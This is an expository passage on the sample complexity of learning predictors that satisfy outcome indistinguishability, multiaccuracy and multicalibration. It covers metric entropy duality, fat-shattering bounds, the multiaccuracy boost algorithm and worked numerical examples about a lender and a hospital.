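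In *A Remark on Two Duality Relations* (2007), Emanuel Milman proved the inequality for arbitrary convex symmetric sets in n dimensions, with log n · log log n in place of c₁ and log n in place of c₂, up to constants. The best earlier general result had lost a factor of √n in the scale. Since n is the number of individuals in X, these losses grow with the population but not with 1/ε. The loss in Theorem 11 depends only on ε, and the theorem also covers infinite populations. Milman was not convinced that the full conjecture must be true.

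The metric entropy duality conjecture appears to be still open. Arya and Mount (August 2026), in *Duality Bounds for Convexified Packing in Hilbert Geometry*, present it as a conjecture and extend the argument about convexified packings to spaces in which the shape of a ball varies from point to point. Paouris and Pathak (2026), in *Optimal Mean Width and Metric Entropy Estimates for Convex Bodies*, describe only the ellipsoid case as settled. No later proof or counterexample seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

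### The cost of dropping convexity

For general classes, the factor ε⁻² in Theorem 11 is necessary up to a logarithmic factor. Hu and colleagues prove this with a population of m equally likely individuals, where m is the largest power of 2 up to 1/(2ε²). At ε = 0.01, m is 4,096, and the individuals can again be the strings of 12 bits. Let F₁ contain all functions with values in [−1, 1], and let F₂ contain only the 4,096 parity tests, which take the values 1 and −1. These tests are the columns of a Hadamard matrix, a square matrix of 1s and −1s whose columns are orthogonal. The 4,096 tests themselves cover F₂, so its metric entropy is at most 12 bits.

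Comparing volumes gives a lower bound on the size of a cover of F₁. A function on X is a point in 4,096-dimensional space, and F₁ is a cube with sides of length 2. Because the tests are orthogonal, the functions within ε of a given function, in the norm from F₂, form a tilted cube with sides of length 2ε√m = 1.28. F₁ has (2/1.28)^4096, or about 2^2637, times the volume of the tilted cube, so covering it takes at least about 2,637 bits, roughly 220 times the 12 bits for F₂. At ε = 0.001, the same calculation gives about 253,000 bits, compared with 18 for F₂, a ratio of about 14,000. In general, the ratio grows at least in proportion to ε⁻²/log(1/ε).

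The gap matters to a learner who covers the wrong class. Suppose the roles are exchanged, so that P contains the 4,096 parity predictors from the start of this section and D contains all tests. At ε = 0.02, Distinguisher Covering would have to cover D at scale 0.01, which takes more than 2,600 bits by a similar volume calculation. The formula in the previous section then gives over two billion samples, although 17 examples are enough to solve the problem.

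The example does not contradict Pietsch's conjecture, because F₂ is not convex. The average of two different parity tests is 0 on half the strings, so it is not a parity test. We can make F₂ convex and symmetric by adding all weighted averages of the tests and their negatives. This leaves the norm from F₂ unchanged, so a cover of F₁ still takes at least 2,637 bits. Distances in the enlarged F₂ are average absolute differences, and comparing its volume with that of a ball of radius ε gives exactly the same ratio as before. Covering it therefore takes at least 2,637 bits instead of 12, and the gap between the two lower bounds disappears.

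The convex version is not a counterexample at any other ε either. Hermann König and Vitali Milman proved in 1987 that duality holds, with fixed constants, whenever the metric entropy is at least a fixed fraction of the dimension. In this construction, the metric entropy is always at least half the dimension. In any family of counterexamples, the metric entropy would have to become a vanishing fraction of the dimension.

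## Learning when the population is unknown

Distinguisher Covering uses μ twice, first to cover the tests and then to compute each candidate's averages. A lender who has only the records of past applicants can do neither exactly. Dwork and colleagues had already shown that O(ε⁻⁴ log(|D|/(εδ))) examples are enough in this setting when the target may be any predictor. Their algorithm starts from a constant predictor and repeatedly corrects it with any test that still has an advantage above ε. It makes O(ε⁻²) corrections. Before each one, it estimates all |D| advantages, which takes O(ε⁻² log(|D|/δ)) examples by Hoeffding's inequality.

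Because the bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests in D, a large D doesn't require many more samples. But the bound gives no guarantee when D is infinite, and very simple sets of tests can be infinite. Suppose the lender wants its average prediction to be right among applicants who earn at least t, for every t. This takes one test for each t, which accepts an applicant who earns at least t and repaid.

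### Fat-shattering dimension

On a sample of n applicants with different incomes, these infinitely many tests behave in only n + 1 ways, because their results depend only on where t falls among the incomes. The fat-shattering dimension, introduced by Michael Kearns and Robert Schapire, measures this kind of simplicity for real-valued functions. A class F shatters the points x₁, …, xₙ with margin γ if there are levels r₁, …, rₙ such that, for every way of marking each point "above" or "below", some f in F has f(xᵢ) ≥ rᵢ + γ at the points marked "above" and f(xᵢ) ≤ rᵢ − γ at the points marked "below". The dimension fat_F(γ) is the largest number of points that F shatters with margin γ, or infinity if there is no largest.

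For the income tests, f_t(x) is 1 if x earns at least t and 0 otherwise. A single applicant x can be shattered with the level 1/2 and any margin up to 1/2, since f_t(x) can be 0 or 1. Two applicants cannot be shattered, because putting the poorer one "above" and the richer one "below" would require a test that is 1 on the poorer and 0 on the richer, and no f_t decreases with income. The dimension is therefore 1, although D is infinite.

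A finite class D has dimension at most log |D|, because shattering n points requires a different function for each of the 2ⁿ patterns.

### The bounds for an arbitrary target

Theorem 15 of Hu and colleagues replaces log |D| with this dimension. If P contains every predictor, the number of examples needed to succeed on every μ satisfies

fat_D(12ε)/8 + log(1 − δ) ≤ sample complexity ≤ O(ε⁻⁴(fat_D(ε/25) log²(2/ε) + log(2/δ))).

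For the income tests, the upper bound is O(ε⁻⁴(log²(2/ε) + log(2/δ))), so a finite sample is enough for all of them at once. The lower bound is trivial because it is below 1. The difficulty of estimating a coin's bias gives a better lower bound of a constant times ε⁻² log(1/δ) examples for small ε and δ.

The lower bound matters for richer sets of tests. Suppose each test accepts applicants who repaid and whose income lies in any of k freely chosen bands. This class shatters 2k applicants but not 2k + 1, since marking 2k + 1 applicants alternately, starting and ending with "above", would take k + 1 bands. For ε up to 1/24, the learner therefore needs at least about k/4 examples, or 250 for a thousand bands. The upper bound also grows in proportion to k, so for fixed ε both bounds give the same dependence of the number of examples on D.

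The two bounds agree less well on ε. Their margins, 12ε and ε/25, differ by a factor of 300, and the dimension can change greatly between them. For ε above 1/12, the lower bound gives no information, since functions with values in [−1, 1] cannot shatter any points with a margin above 1.

To prove the lower bound, let μ be uniform on n points that D shatters with margin 12ε, and let g be the difference between two predictors. D contains a test that is at least 12ε above the shattering levels where g is positive and at least 12ε below them elsewhere, and another test with the opposite pattern. The first test minus the second is at least 24ε where g is positive and at most −24ε elsewhere, so their inner products with g differ by at least 24ε times the average of |g|. One of these inner products must be at least 12ε times that average in absolute value. Predictors within 2ε of each other in the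 norm from D are therefore within 1/6 in ℓ1 distance. Covering all predictors on n equally likely points at that scale takes at least n/8 bits, so by the counting bound from the previous section, the learner needs at least n/8 + log(1 − δ) examples. The counting bound also applies to learners that know μ, so they would still need this many examples on this population.

### The multiaccuracy boost algorithm

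The upper bound comes from an algorithm that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues and Kim and colleagues had developed for fairness. It works as follows:

1. Start with p(x) = 1/2 for everyone.
2. Take a fresh batch of m examples (xᵢ, oᵢ), and simulate an outcome oᵢ′ for each individual from the current prediction p(xᵢ).
3. Look for a function d, either a test in D or the negative of one, for which the average of d(xᵢ)(oᵢ − oᵢ′) over the batch is at least 3ε/5.
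4. If there is one, add (ε/5)d(x) to p(x) for every x, replace values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1, and return to step 2.
5. If there is none, output p.

No step requires μ. The learner compares real outcomes with simulated ones on the same individuals, and the batch stands in for the population.

Suppose m is large enough that, for every test, the batch averages of d(xᵢ)oᵢ and d(xᵢ)oᵢ′ are each within ε/5 of their expected values. If the algorithm stops at step 5, every advantage is at most 3ε/5 + 2ε/5 = ε, as required. If it shifts p instead, then ⟨p* − p, d⟩ is at least 3ε/5 − 2ε/5 = ε/5. Write ‖f‖² for E[f(x)²], which is at most 1 for any test. Before clipping, the shift reduces the squared distance to the target by

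‖p* − p‖² − ‖p* − p − (ε/5)d‖² = (2ε/5)⟨p* − p, d⟩ − (ε²/25)‖d‖² ≥ 2ε²/25 − ε²/25 = ε²/25.

Clipping cannot undo this gain, because p*(x) lies between 0 and 1 and clipping only moves p(x) closer to it.

The squared distance starts at no more than 1/4, since p* is never more than 1/2 away from the first guess. So there can be at most 6.25/ε² shifts, or 625 at ε = 0.1. Hu and colleagues allow 16/ε² rounds in their algorithm listing and 25/ε² in their proof, and both are enough.

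In practice the algorithm may make far fewer shifts than the general limit, which is 250,000 when ε = 0.005. In the lender's example, the first guess gives the single test, for minority applicants who repaid, an advantage of 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.01. Each shift lowers the minority's predictions by 0.001 and the advantage by 0.0001. If the estimates were exact, the algorithm would stop after about 70 shifts, when the advantage falls below 0.003 and the minority's predictions are near 0.43.

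The batch size m must still be large enough for infinitely many tests. Peter Bartlett and Philip Long proved in 1995 that about ε⁻²(fat_D(ε/25) log²(2/ε) + log(2/δ)) examples are enough to estimate the average of every function in a class to within ε/5, on any population. Multiplying this by the number of rounds, O(ε⁻²), gives the upper bound in Theorem 15. Each round uses a new batch because p depends on the earlier batches, so they can't provide an independent check. Dwork and colleagues, whose algorithm has the same structure, described new batches as the naive choice and noted that other methods use fewer examples.

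### When the target belongs to a known class

A learner that knows p* belongs to a smaller class P may need far fewer examples. An older result on ℓ1 error yields a bound like the one above with fat_P(ε²/20) in place of fat_D(ε/25), so the learner can rely on whichever dimension is smaller. But both can be infinite even when the learner needs no data, as in the earlier example of the split population. Hu and colleagues left a full characterization of the sample complexity in this case as an open question.

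Hu and Peale answered it the same year with the mutual fat-shattering dimension. For a margin η, fat_η(P, D) is the size of the largest set of points that P and D both shatter with margin η, each with its own levels. In the split population, P shatters only sets inside one half and D only sets inside the other, so the mutual dimension is 0. In general, the number of examples is at least

Ω(fat_{√(3ε)}(P, D)) − 1

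and at most about

ε⁻⁶(fat_{ε/7}(P, D) + log(1/δ)),

leaving out logarithmic factors. Their predictions run from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1, which doubles every advantage but does not affect the exponents.

The lower bound has a square root because P and D each contribute a margin. On a set that P shatters with margin η, two predictors whose patterns disagree at half the points differ by at least 2η at those points, and so by at least η on average over the set. If D also shatters the set with margin η, the argument for Theorem 15 shows that some test distinguishes the two predictors with advantage at least η². Exponentially many patterns disagree with one another at close to half the points. When η² is 3ε, the learner has to tell the corresponding predictors apart, which takes a number of examples proportional to the size of the set.

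The upper bound was harder to prove. If D is very rich, some test will always fit the noise in a small batch, so step 3 of the boost algorithm fails. Hu and Peale replace the search with a task they call correlation maximization. The learner uses the knowledge that the target is in P to find a function, not necessarily in D, that correlates with the outcomes nearly as well as the best test does. They reduce this task to comparative learning, a problem about classifiers in which the labels come from a classifier in a class S and the learner's error must be within ε of the best error in a second class B.

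They solve comparative learning by combining the two classes. For each s in S and b in B, they define a partial classifier that gives the common label where s and b agree and is undefined where they disagree. If s produced the labels, this partial classifier is wrong or undefined exactly where b is wrong, so a learner that competes with all the partial classifiers also competes with B. The combined class shatters exactly the sets that both S and B shatter, and earlier results on partial classifiers give the sample size. Correlation maximization takes about ε⁻⁴ examples, and running it once for each of O(ε⁻²) corrections would account for the total of ε⁻⁶.

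At a particular tolerance ε, there is a gap between the theorem's conditions for when a finite sample is enough and when it is not. Let P have margin η₁ and D have margin η₂. A finite sample is enough if the mutual dimension is finite for some margins with 2η₁ + 4η₂ < ε, and no finite sample is enough if it is infinite for some margins with η₁η₂ > 2ε. With equal margins and ε = 0.01, the first condition concerns margins below about 0.0017 and the second concerns margins above about 0.141. If the mutual dimension becomes infinite between these values as the margins shrink, the theorem may not determine whether the learner can reach that tolerance. The theorem does give an exact condition for reaching every tolerance with finite samples, which is that the mutual dimension is finite at every margin.

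Because the mutual dimension is symmetric in P and D, exchanging them roughly preserves the sample size, as it did when the learner knew μ. The guarantee is weaker here because it compares the exchanged task at tolerance ε with the original at tolerance ε²/147 and loses a factor of about ε⁻⁶. Hu and Peale tabulate which tasks have this symmetry. Multiaccuracy has it whether or not the learner knows μ, but multicalibration has it only in the distribution-free setting, where the bounds above also apply to it.

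When the learner knows μ, the symmetry fails for multicalibration, which can then need far more examples than multiaccuracy. Distinguisher Covering does not carry over because multicalibration restricts each test to the individuals who received a particular prediction, and two tests that are interchangeable on the whole population may not be interchangeable within that group.

### The cost of multicalibration

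In OI terms, multicalibration corresponds to sample-access tests, which use the prediction as well as the individual and the outcome. Dwork and colleagues showed that either requirement can be used to enforce the other, but the tolerance changes considerably. Suppose every group makes up at least a fraction γ of the population and predictions take m possible values. Their conversion uses an OI tolerance of α²γ/m to keep the average error to α among people in the same group with the same predicted value, except for values that are rare in the group. With α = γ = 0.1 and m = 10, the tolerance is 0.0001. It is so small because α limits the average error among only those people, and there may be very few of them.

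Hu and colleagues measure multicalibration error by splitting [0, 1] into k intervals and taking the largest value of |E[(p(x) − p*(x)) d(x)]| over all tests and intervals, counting only individuals whose prediction lies in the interval. They do not divide by the size of this group. The only change to the boost algorithm is that it searches for a test and an interval together and shifts only the predictions in that interval. Restricting the tests to intervals raises their fat-shattering dimension by at most 1, so the upper bound is the same as for OI and does not depend on k. The lower bound becomes fat_D(12kε)/8 + log(1 − δ), because a test's advantage can be as much as k times the largest error in one interval.

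By this measure, the stricter goal seems to need almost no extra samples, but a maximum over intervals can be small even when the total error is large. If predictions are spread evenly over 100 values and each is wrong by 0.5, every value accounts for 1% of the population, so the largest term is only 0.005. The expected calibration error (ECE) instead adds the terms for all predicted values, which gives 0.5 in this example. For multicalibration, one computes this sum within each group and takes the largest.

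*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* determines the number of examples needed under ECE, up to logarithmic factors. Ordinary calibration, with no groups, takes about ε⁻² examples, since a learner can estimate the overall rate of yes outcomes and predict it for everyone. Multicalibration takes about ε⁻³ if the number of groups can grow as some fixed positive power of 1/ε. If the number of groups, |G|, is fixed, it takes only about ε⁻², because the groups divide the population into at most 2^|G| cells and the learner can predict the observed rate in each cell.

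The ε⁻³ lower bound comes from a population of m types of individual, with m close to 1/ε, whose outcome probabilities rise from one type to the next. A collection of polylogarithmically many groups in m is enough to force the learner to predict each type's probability accurately. On this collection, the average prediction error is at most O(log m) times the multicalibration error, so a learner that meets the target must estimate the probabilities to within about 1/m. This takes about m² observations per type, or about m³ in total. The lower bound holds even for learners that randomize their predictions, as the matching algorithm does.

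In this algorithm's ε⁻³ bound, ε limits the ECE, whereas in the ε⁻⁴ bound of Hu and colleagues it limits only the largest term, so the exponents are not directly comparable. With about 1/ε intervals, each term must be at most ε² to guarantee an ECE of about ε, which turns ε⁻⁴ into ε⁻⁸. After a similar conversion, *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* puts the original algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues at ε⁻⁷. Hu and Peale add the errors over predicted values, so their ε⁻⁶ bound concerns the same kind of error as the ε⁻³ bound. However, their bound covers infinite classes of tests and a restricted P, and their learner must output a single fixed predictor.

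The learner needs still more samples when it must predict several properties of an outcome that is not just yes or no. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that predicts the mean, variance and skewness of each patient's length of stay. Each property after the mean depends on the earlier ones, and predicting it without them can make multicalibration impossible. Suppose half the patients always stay one day and half always stay two. The variance is 0 for each kind of patient, but it is 1/4 among everyone who receives the prediction 0. If the predictor also gives the mean, the two kinds of patient receive different predictions, and the variance within each group is 0, as predicted.

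For k ≥ 2 linked properties, Lu and colleagues prove that the sample size is about ε^−(k+2), again up to logarithmic factors and with a number of groups that may grow polynomially in 1/ε. The mean and the mean absolute deviation together take about ε⁻⁴ examples, and the hospital's three properties take about ε⁻⁵. Their error is a form of ECE that groups individuals by their full list of predictions and adds up the errors in all k properties. As before, the exponent comes from the hard population, which now has about ε^−k types arranged in a k-dimensional grid, each needing about ε⁻² observations.
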